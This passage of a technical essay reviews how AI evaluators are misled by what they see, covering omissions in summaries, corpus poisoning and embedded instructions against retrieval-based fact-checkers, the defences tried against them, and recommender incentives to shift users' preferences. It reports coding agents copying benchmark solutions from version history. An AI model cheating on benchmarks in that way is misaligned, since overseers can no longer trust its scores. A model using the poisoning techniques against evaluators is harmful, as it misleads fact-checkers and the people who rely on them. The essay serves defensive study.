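AI summaries look better when judged by overall ratings. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) found that only 6.8 percent of AI summaries at a Dutch hospital scored low on completeness. A summary can apparently satisfy a reviewer while omitting several facts that a doctor would consider important if someone pointed them out. Clinicians also leave out information. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), the AI summary received the higher rating in 25 of 70 cases, and some of the clinicians' summaries in those cases lacked detail or context.

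Automatic checks have trouble detecting omissions even when given the fact to look for. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. The best existing method they tried rated the summary that omitted the fact as more suspect 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. They then changed the fact in the source and measured how far this lowered the likelihood a language model assigned to the same summary. The likelihood should drop if the summary contains the fact. This raised the figure to between 76 and 83 percent, but much of the gain disappeared when they corrected for the effect of wording. The method also requires someone to choose the fact to test, which is the hard part when nobody knows what is missing.

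Leaving out a qualification can make a claim too broad, for example by turning a result about the participants in one trial into a claim about patients in general. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original papers or abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

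Asking for accuracy often made this worse. When the prompt told models to avoid inaccuracies, DeepSeek's rate rose from 26 to 67 percent and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60 percent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4 percent. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But an evaluator clearly can't assume that a summary is accurate just because the prompt asked for accuracy.

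### Summaries of summaries

When a record is too long to summarize in one step, a model can split it into parts, summarize each part, and then summarize the summaries until the result is short enough. This is called recursive summarization. The billing company could summarize its log of 400 events in 20 batches, combine the 20 summaries in groups of five, and then combine the four results. If the mention of a failed test has a 0.9 probability of being kept at each of these three levels, it reaches the final summary with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent. If the evaluator needs three such facts and each is kept or dropped independently, all three reach the final summary only 39 percent of the time.

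Selecting drafts for approval can make this much worse. Suppose the last level writes eight drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, under the same assumptions as before. The failed test gets through that level 43 percent of the time and through all three levels 35 percent of the time. If every level selected its drafts this way, the failure would reach the judge only 8 percent of the time.

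Real summarizers drop some kinds of facts more often than others. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) reports that tools for writing up medical consultations most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. An average survival rate can hide this. If half the facts always survive and the other half survive each of three levels with probability 0.8, 76 percent of all facts survive, but only 51 percent of the vulnerable half do.

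Deep research agents often work through a similar chain. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the sentences written by each component of three such systems were supported by the component's input and kept the right citations. They did not measure omissions. In two of the systems, components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 and 14.9 percent of sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarized several documents together made mistakes in 62 percent of sentences, and the next component, which wrote research notes, made them in 70.8 percent.

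The component that wrote AI-Q's final report had a lower error rate of 30.9 percent, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the errors in the finished reports to it. Many faulty notes may never have reached the report. The tracing method also works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it may miss earlier mistakes in the same sentence. Across the three systems, the cited sources supported 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 percent of the claims that needed a citation.

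When the researchers removed one level of rewriting by giving AI-Q's final component the original snippets instead of the notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on a larger set of questions. The overall quality score hardly changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Summaries of what agents did

People who review AI agents face the same problem with long logs. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that summarizes each action separately. The summarizer is meant to drop details specific to one codebase and keep the action's purpose, so that searches for a function in two different programs get similar summaries. The tool maps similar summaries close together and highlights areas where one group of agents has more actions than the others. A reviewer can click on any point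 to read the summary and the original command.

With this tool, the researchers found that agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 had copied solutions from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. The summaries made such discoveries faster. In three tests, reviewers following the tool's suggested order would on average have reached the first confirmed misbehavior at the first, fourth and third action with summaries, compared with the third, eighth and 31st without them.

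But a detail that looks specific to one codebase may be the evidence that an action is cheating. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that looked up a solution in the version history, the model called it a routine step and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. A summary that says "searched the project history" could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so the reviewer should be able to see the original command. The highlighting also depends on differences between groups, so a trick that every group used equally often wouldn't stand out.

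Zhong and colleagues calibrated the summarizer's prompt on harmless actions by checking that actions with the same purpose got similar summaries. This calibration doesn't reward the summarizer for a reviewer's approval, as the billing company's choice among eight drafts does.

### Separating ordinary error from optimization

Most of the error rates for summaries come from prompted general-purpose models that received no reward from the summary's reader. Developers have trained many of these models on people's preferences, which may have encouraged broad, confident statements, but tests of the finished models can't separate that cause from others. Wen and colleagues could isolate the effect of training by comparing the same models before and after it, but those models wrote programs and arguments about a passage, not summaries of an agent's work. There is little evidence on summarizers trained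 for a reviewer's approval, and the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Engineers can check whether selection is removing bad news in their own system by counting favourable and unfavourable omissions separately. If the highest-scoring draft leaves out failed tests much more often than a random draft does, but leaves out passed tests no more often, the selection is removing bad news. Engineers need to compare these rates with those of the same summarizer before training or selection, because ordinary summarizers also leave out some kinds of content more than others, as the medical tools do when they drop normal findings. They also need to list the important facts from the log before reading any summaries, since a list made from the summaries would miss whatever the summaries left out.

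## Securing retrieved documents against outside manipulation

The billing company controls its summarizer, but outsiders can edit some of the documentation pages in its coding agent's log. Any evaluator that searches the web or a shared wiki before giving a verdict has the same problem, even if nobody rewards the retriever based on the verdict.

Generative engine optimization is an ordinary marketing practice in which companies prepare web pages so that AI search tools will find, summarize and cite them (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *GPE*). Corpus poisoning uses similar methods to spread falsehoods, and it requires no access to the retriever or the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could get malicious content into widely used collections, including snapshots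 of Wikipedia, for under $60.

### Reaching the evaluator and convincing it

A planted document succeeds only if the retriever returns it for the target question and the model that reads it then accepts what it says. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, call these conditions retrievability and generation effectiveness. If a document has a 90 percent chance of being retrieved and, once retrieved, a 60 percent chance of being accepted, it succeeds 54 percent of the time. The two conditions can conflict, because text written only to rank highly may read as nonsense. Qazi and colleagues point out that a fact-checker is a harder target than a search engine, since the text must rank highly and also push the fact-checker towards one particular wrong verdict. Language models can now write fluent text that does both.

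The first test, getting a planted document retrieved, is easier than the size of most collections suggests. A retriever returns the *k* passages that score highest for a question, often five or ten, whether it searches a thousand documents or a billion. Honest documents on other subjects don't compete for those places. Five planted documents make up only 0.00005 percent of a collection of ten million, but they can fill half the places when the retriever returns ten.

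Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured this first step on its own. For each of 300 scientific queries, they added five documents written for that query to a collection of 5,183. The additions were 0.1 percent of the collection, but they filled five of the top ten places on average in a search that combined two ranking methods. They also pushed out real evidence, and the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3 to 54.7 percent.

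An outsider rarely knows the exact query, so these figures are close to a worst case. When the planted documents reflected only about a fifth of the useful words in a long query, at least one of them still reached the top ten 39.5 percent of the time. However, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) argues that most poisoning experiments use much simpler retrieval than real systems, which often cut documents into pieces and rank them a second time. A planted document may not survive both steps.

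Search can also amplify a whole class of documents, even without any single target. In a simulation reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), synthetic pages written to rank well made up 67 percent of the collection but more than 80 percent of the results. The answers stayed accurate because the synthetic pages were of good quality. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the evidence came from synthetic pages.

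### How recent models respond to planted text

The best-known early result is PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2025). According to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), five planted texts per question were enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 percent of the time. The models in those experiments are now old.

Newer models are not reliably safer. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five kinds of planted text, using only questions that the system had previously answered correctly. They planted one document of at most 100 words per question and gave each model the five highest-ranked passages. The most effective kind got the wrong answer into 91 to 99 percent of GPT-5.2's replies, depending on the question set, compared with 69 to 91 percent for GPT-5.5 and 48 to 60 percent for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

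Different models were vulnerable to different kinds of text. The kind that worked best on GPT-5.2 succeeded only 53 to 57 percent of the time on GPT-5.5, so a system that resists one kind may still be vulnerable to another. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every reply that contained the wrong answer as a successful attack, including any that mentioned it only to reject it.

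Some models react to a planted document by giving no answer. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested search agents, models that run their own searches, by inserting a forged document into the search results. A program improved the forgeries by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. The table shows first-round results for 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents. An answer counted as correct only if the forgery had played no part in the agent's reasoning.

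| Model | Correct without forgery | Correct with forgery | Relied on the forgery | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% | 48% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% | 8% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% | 12% | 57% |

GLM-5.1 seldom accepted the forgery, but it still lost most of its correct answers. For an evaluator, failing to reach a verdict is safer than reaching a wrong one if a person then reviews the case. But it still lets an outsider block a correct verdict without convincing the evaluator of anything false, and every blocked case takes up a reviewer's time. If the pipeline lets undecided cases through by default, blocking the verdict gets the outsider the same result as a wrong verdict in their favor.

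The researchers also described the current forgery methods to the agents in advance. GLM-5.1's accuracy recovered to 82 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 relied on the forgery less often (7 percent, down from 24), but it gave no answer in 82 percent of cases and was still correct in only 11 percent. The warning made it more cautious but did not help it identify the false document.

Being able to search further doesn't help much if nothing prompts the agent to do it. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in an artificial web where true articles were freely available. The accuracy of six frontier models fell sharply. They searched hardly more than before, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

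### Fact-checkers with one, two or three false documents

Most of these experiments concern question-answering systems. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* and find comparatively little research on attacks against fact-checking models, although the amount is rising.

Wang and colleagues' GPE benchmark tests such models on 638 claims about politics, entertainment, science, medicine, history and everyday life. Human annotators labeled each claim true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The fact-checker receives three documents about a claim, and the researchers replace none, one, two or all three with planted ones. The claim and its correct label stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the evidence.

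The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right label. "Altered documents" are real reports in which someone has changed a decisive fact, such as a date or a dose. "Embedded instructions" are passages that tell the model what to conclude.

| Method and type of planted text | 0 of 3 planted | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgment, altered documents | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
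| One direct judgment, embedded instructions | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Arguments for both sides first, altered documents | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Evidence assessed in stages, altered documents | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Evidence assessed in stages, embedded instructions | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

Accuracy starts near 50 percent because the six labels are hard to tell apart. With direct judgments, it falls with each planted document, even while planted documents are still a minority. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy followed the same pattern with altered documents, falling from 52.7 to 39.2, 30.4 and 8.8 percent.

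Assessing the evidence in stages protected GPT-5.4 well against embedded instructions, because the model could recognize such text and set it aside. It gave no comparable protection against altered documents, which look like normal reports. Writing out the arguments for both sides made the results much worse, perhaps because the model then built a case for the false document. With one altered document, this second method's score fell less sharply, from 82.5 to 61.4 points, when nearby labels received partial credit, so many of its errors were neighbouring labels rather than complete reversals.

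The extra document's content does more harm than the clutter it adds. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors that the judge found by only two to five percentage points. Removing evidence also seems less dangerous than adding false evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed evidence from fact-checking models over several rounds, and at most 2.98 percent of verdicts switched directly between "supported" and "refuted". A fact-checker can report that it doesn't know when its evidence is missing, but a convincing forgery gives it no obvious reason to do so.

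Planted text can also damage a fact-checker during training. Qazi and colleagues added false passages only to the collection from which they trained a small fact-checking model, then tested the model on clean evidence. In the worst case, false passages made up 7.4 percent of the collection but 35.2 percent of the passages retrieved for training. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall across labels, fell from 0.280 to 0.148. This result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the billing company fine-tunes its judge on logs that contain planted pages, removing the pages later won't undo what the judge has learned.

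Some systems try to prevent such errors with rules about when a verdict may stand. The fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge found at least one passage that clearly takes that side. If passages point in opposite directions, it must answer "conflicting evidence". These rules stop a model from inventing a verdict without any source, but one persuasive planted passage can still meet the requirement when no honest source addresses the claim. If honest sources contradict it, the planted passage can force a verdict of "conflicting evidence". Telling the model to abstain when in doubt is a weaker defense still, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that it fails with small models.

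### Judging documents separately and counting votes

If the evaluator reads all the documents together, one of them can change how it understands the rest. It can avoid this by judging each document alone and then combining the verdicts. Suppose a fact-checker retrieves *k* documents, *m* of them planted, and takes a majority vote on whether a claim is true. If each honest document leads to the right verdict and each planted one to the wrong verdict, the result is right whenever

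*k* − *m* > *m*, which means *m* < *k*/2.

With ten documents, the verdict stays the same if up to four are planted, however persuasive they are. Five planted documents produce a tie, and six reverse the result. In the experiment by Sung and colleagues, planted documents took an average of five of the top ten places, the smallest number at which this guarantee fails.

The guarantee also assumes that honest documents are always clear and correct. Suppose instead that each honest document leads to the right verdict 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that the right verdict needs at least six of ten votes.

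| Planted documents among ten | Right verdict if honest documents never mislead | Right verdict if each honest document is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 58% |
| 4 | 100% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% (tie) | 0% (tie at best) |

Many retrieved documents don't bear on the claim. If only four of the ten do and the others produce no vote, two planted documents are enough for a tie. Protection therefore depends on how many honest documents settle the question, which is often far fewer than *k*.

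This may explain some of the results for RobustRAG, a defense that processes passages separately and combines the answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it with one planted document among the five that the model saw. A perfect vote would always overrule that one document, but with the kind of text that worked best on GPT-5.2, the planted answer still appeared in between 12 and 36 percent of replies, down from between 91 and 99 percent without the defense.

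Voting also loses answers that depend on several documents. If one page names the company that made a part and another gives the date that company closed, neither page alone shows when production of the part ended. Bin Munir and colleagues tried several settings of a simplified version of RobustRAG on 30 attacked questions. With the best setting, the planted answer appeared 6.7 percent of the time, but the system answered only 36.7 percent of the questions correctly. An unprotected system that was not under attack was right 76 percent of the time on a larger sample. The defense also required 31 to 36 model calls per question. All of these tests used GPT-3.5, so a current model might lose fewer answers.

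A less drastic option lets the model read all the documents but blocks the internal connections it would use to interpret one in light of another. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, found that this substantially reduced the effect of planted text and worked well with other defenses. The method requires control over how the model runs, so people who use a model through a company's interface can't apply it.

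### Limiting which sources count

One person can sway a vote among documents by writing many of them. The operator can limit each publisher to one place in the view, so that an outsider needs five publishers rather than five pages to force a tie among ten documents. This helps only if new publishers are hard to create, but anyone can register five websites. The limit also discards evidence when the best documents come from the same institution, as several reports on one drug might.

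A stricter rule admits only sources from an approved list. The billing company could let its agent read only the official documentation for its programming language. That would keep out planted forum posts, but also the post in which another user first described the leap-year fault. The company's protection would still depend on who can edit the official pages.

An approved source can also be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 outdated documents on questions it could mostly answer unaided. In medicine, the model followed the outdated document in 74 of 83 cases. It did so much less often in law (12 of 46), policy (2 of 15) and programming (2 of 18), although the last two samples are very small. Nobody had written these documents to deceive. A provenance check should therefore cover a document's date and whether something newer has replaced it, as well as who published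 it.

Attaching trust labels to sources and leaving the model to weigh them, as operators sometimes do, creates another weak point. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), swapping the labels while keeping the evidence the same changed a fact-checking agent's verdict on about 7 percent of 984 claims. Among the 29 claims where this happened most consistently, the agent usually moved to or from abstaining and seldom reversed its verdict. An outsider who can get a page labeled as trustworthy therefore gains some influence, whatever the page contains. The altered documents in GPE are written in the style of real reports, so the operator has to establish the source from the publisher's own copy rather than from the style.

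### Screening for suspicious text

Planted documents often repeat one message, so a filter can look for repetition. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculate which words in each document most influence the model's answer. They flag a set of documents if the same influential words recur across it. With balanced settings, this caught 88 percent of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13 percent of clean ones.

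At these rates, most of the filter's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If outsiders targeted 100 out of 10,000 questions, the filter would correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,300 others, making roughly 94 percent of its alarms false. When at least three honest documents supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 percent, although this comes from only 17 sets of documents. Throwing out everything the filter flags would therefore lose some of the best-supported evidence. The method isn't designed to find a single planted document, and it needs access to the model's internal calculations. Chen and colleagues tested it only on small models.

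Other filters remove documents that match the query too closely. Sung and colleagues measured the harm to search quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a search ranks relevant documents. A lenient filter removed every document that repeated the full query. On clean scientific documents it lowered the score only from 0.465 to 0.440, but on a second collection it halved the score, from 0.267 to 0.134. When the planted documents matched fewer words of the query, a filter strict enough to remove most of them lowered the clean scores to 0.082 and 0.065, which makes the search almost useless.

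Qazi and colleagues filter with less computation by retrieving 20 sentences and keeping the ten that best match the others in both meaning and vocabulary. Their filter caught 70 to 86 percent of fluent false sentences, and on clean collections it changed the F1 score by no more than 0.012. An older filter reportedly caught 94 percent of cruder attacks but only 27 to 38 percent of these fluent sentences, and in one case the fact-checker did worse with it than with no filter. The new filter could also fail against sentences written to evade it, since the false sentences in this test were written without it in mind.

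Bin Munir and colleagues tested their own filters against documents reworded to get past them. On one set of questions, their standard combination of filters had cut the planted answer's success rate from 67 to 3 percent, but the rate was 32 percent when the documents were reworded. It fell to 15 percent when a language model also checked each document against its own knowledge, which added 16 to 19 seconds per question. On questions that require several documents, the system answered 58 percent correctly with the standard filters, compared with 74 percent before any attack, partly because the filters removed legitimate evidence.

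A filter can also work before the documents reach the model. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) change how the retriever scores documents by splitting them into parts or masking some of their words. They report fewer successful attacks with four retrievers. Once an attack has succeeded, the operator has to decide how much to delete. Cui and Liu warn that removing a whole passage because of one false sentence also discards the sound text around it. Their method tries to trace the error to the exact words that caused it.

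### Searching a second, independent collection

An evaluator can also run a second search and check whether it leads to the same verdict. If a planted document has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the first search's results and, independently, a 20 percent chance of appearing in the second's, it appears in both only 18 percent of the time. When the two verdicts differ, the evaluator can pass the case to a person. The benefit depends almost entirely on the two searches being independent.

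Rewording the question doesn't make a second look at the documents independent of the first, and neither does comparing the documents with a different model. When Zhurekbay and colleagues reworded queries before searching, the most effective kind of planted text against GPT-5.2 still succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time, at least as often as before. The first filter designed by Bin Munir and colleagues examined the retrieved documents with a different model from the retriever's. On one set of questions, the planted answer succeeded 32 percent of the time with that separate model and 33 percent with the retriever's own. In both experiments, the second look was at the same collection, which still contained the planted documents.

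A different document collection can supply evidence that the first one lacks. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge was checking an agent's claims about published lists of favourite films, but a website blocked four of the eight lists. The judge assumed the claims were plausible and passed the agent's work. A second judge, which had also received a hint about the outcome, looked for an archived copy of one blocked list and found that the film wasn't on it. An archive from before an attack would not contain the planted text, but it would also miss any real news since then. It is still uncertain how much a separate collection helps against a determined attacker, because the experiments with planted documents varied the search but not the collection.

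For the billing company, running the leap-year test is a better second check than searching more web pages. If the people who write the documentation can't change the test environment, a planted page that calls the repair safe can't affect whether the test passes.

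## Using clicks and ratings when the system chooses what people see

Users of a video app grade it by watching a clip to the end, skipping it or tapping a heart, and the app's ranking program uses those reactions to decide what to show next. Each user is an evaluator, the ranking program is the selector, and the feed is the view. In this case, the evaluators are grading the selector itself, which also chooses what they see.

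A higher click rate may therefore mean that the feed has improved, or that something has happened to the users or to the record of their reactions. Suppose a news app has 500 keen readers, who click on 20 percent of the articles they see about political rows, and 500 casual readers, who click on 5 percent. If both groups see equally many, the click rate for such articles is 12.5 percent. A month later it is 17.5 percent. Any of these changes could have caused the rise:

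| Effect | What happened | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The app now shows five in six of these articles to keen readers | 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 5% |
| A changed mix of users | 400 casual readers stopped using the app | (500 × 20% + 100 × 5%) / 600 |
| Changed preferences | The casual readers stayed, and now click on 15 percent | (20% + 15%) / 2 |

If casual readers see fewer of these articles, they may be better off, but the app also collects less data about their interests and could miss a later change in them. If casual readers have left, the average click rate no longer includes the people the app served worst. If their tastes have changed, the click rate can't show whether they would welcome the change. To tell these effects apart, engineers need a record of who saw what, a count of who left, and the clicks of the same people over time.

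### Correcting for what people had a chance to see

Suppose a feed fills 1,000 places by showing item A 900 times and item B 100 times. A gets 90 clicks and B gets 20. If the feed ranks items by total clicks and gives the leader 900 of every 1,000 places, A stays on top. After ten rounds, A has about 900 clicks and B has about 200. A's lead has grown from 70 clicks to 700, although people are twice as likely to click on B when they see it.

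How far this entrenches A depends on the ranking rule. If the feed divided its places in proportion to the previous round's clicks, B would get 18 percent of the places in the next round, 31 percent in the one after, and eventually nearly all of them. If the feed instead gave most places to the leader, B would never catch up.

Weighting by exposure corrects the ranking. Engineers divide each item's clicks by the share of places it filled:

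A: 90 / 0.9 = 100  B: 20 / 0.1 = 200

These figures estimate how many clicks each item would have had in all 1,000 places, and B now ranks first. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting because each click counts in inverse proportion to the chance that the feed showed the item. The estimate for B is less precise because the feed showed B only 100 times. B's true click rate could plausibly be between 12 and 28 percent, compared with 8 to 12 percent for A.

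Weighting can't help with an item that the feed never showed, because there are no clicks to weight. Weighting also assumes that similar people saw both items. If the feed showed B only to its likely fans, 20 percent is too high for everyone else, and engineers would have to calculate the weights separately for each kind of user.

Filling some places at random avoids both problems and is one way to decouple feedback from the system's own choices. If A and B each get 50 random places per round, after ten rounds A should have about 50 clicks and B about 100, from 500 showings each. If B had been a poor item with a click rate of 5 percent, the feed would have lost only two or three clicks per round by showing it in those places.

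The billing company's retriever has the same problem, since it learns from the events cited in approvals and the judge can cite only events it saw. If the engineers gave two of the 20 places to randomly chosen events, a failed test that the retriever had left out would reach the judge in about one case in 190. This would do little to improve any single verdict, but over thousands of cases the engineers could learn which events the retriever undervalues. The training signal would still be flawed, because a judge is unlikely to cite a failed test as a reason for approval. Correcting for exposure has the same limit in a feed. If B gets its clicks from a misleading headline, the correction moves B to the top sooner.

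### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its results by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a program's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm gets a driver to brake in time and so changes the alarm's own data.

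Developers often train a recommender to maximize only the next click. Changing a user raises clicks later, so this training doesn't encourage it. The incentive still exists, because changing the user would raise the score, but the recommender doesn't learn to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They then asked whether changing the training method could reveal it, even with the same reward.

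They wrote two small "unit tests" to find out. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing that high adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next round easier. A program fails the test if it learns to guess high.

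The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating represents a recommender giving up some accuracy now to make its task easier later, which its developers want to avoid.

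Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Many learners failed, however, when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side, scores them at intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

This result follows from the rewards in the table. A learner that cooperates most of the time scores about 0 per round, while one that defects scores about −0.5. The cooperator is ahead when the outer loop compares them because its earlier moves have improved its situation. The outer loop then copies it, even though defecting would have given a higher reward at every step. Neither loop has to plan ahead, because keeping whatever scored well is enough, as in best-of-*n* selection. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter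 intervals between comparisons.

The failure can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even when set to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that were already favourable, and it attributed the good results to cooperation.

A company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks has, in effect, an outer optimization loop. Each version may optimize only for immediate clicks, but the monthly comparison favors any version that has changed its users in ways that make them click more or has driven away those who rarely click.

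Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. A defector that follows a cooperator earns 0.5, and a cooperator that follows a defector earns −1, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

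The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The mix of users and their interests would therefore change even without an outer loop, and the experiment measured whether adding one increased those changes. With population-based training as the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, so the problem may not appear in a weak model.

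Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. So even if a remedy passes the unit tests, developers still have to test it on something closer to their own system.

### Estimating and penalizing changes in preference

Hiding the incentive may not be enough, because even a short-sighted recommender can push users in a systematic direction. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and propose estimating the push before deployment.

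Their method starts with records of past feeds and the items people chose from them. A model learns to infer each person's current preferences from this history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a feed, have the model predict the choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

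They then compare the forecast with changes they consider safe. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the preferences would have developed with a random feed. For each item the user chooses, they compare how much the user values it under the new preferences with how much the user would have valued it under the baseline. A large gap suggests that the recommender has changed the user's preferences to fit the items.

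They tested this on simulated users who were easier to predict when they held certain preferences, so a recommender that planned ahead had an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, measured by each standard.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
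| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead looks best if only users' current preferences count, but the items it led them to choose had no value by their initial preferences. Rewarding it on all three standards prevented most of this but reduced its engagement by about 30 percent.

These figures rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. In a harder test, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with a model learned from the records. That model gave the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. It gave the penalized one 15.15, when its true score was 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly but overrated the recommender that had trained against it without a penalty, much as a frozen judge can overrate a summary chosen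 to score well with that judge.

Deciding which changes are harmful is harder. People's preferences naturally change, and a recommender that kept them fixed would also do harm. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare against users who could take in all the available content and decide for themselves how to develop. No such users exist, so they use a random feed, which removes the recommender's influence but still affects people in ways that depend on what the collection contains. They also acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on a recommender that did nothing wrong, such as one that introduced people to a kind of music they came to love.

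Krueger and colleagues prefer a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. This approach avoids having to define harm, but it leaves unintended changes unmeasured. The penalty catches some of those changes, but somebody has to choose its baseline.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

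A system that learns what people want while also acting on them may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines terms for this. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal it learns depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can uncover the goal but not alter it. It is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it learns. Some processes fall between the two. They are unriggable but still influenceable, because the agent can't change the average but can change the result in particular cases.

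In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". The rule "do what the parent says" falls into different categories depending on what the parents would answer.

| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Category |
|---|---|---|
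| The same thing, whichever it is | Reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer, with equal and independent chances | Leaves the odds at one half, but settles the answer when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "Banker" from the mother and "doctor" from the father, as the child knows | Decides the career | Riggable |

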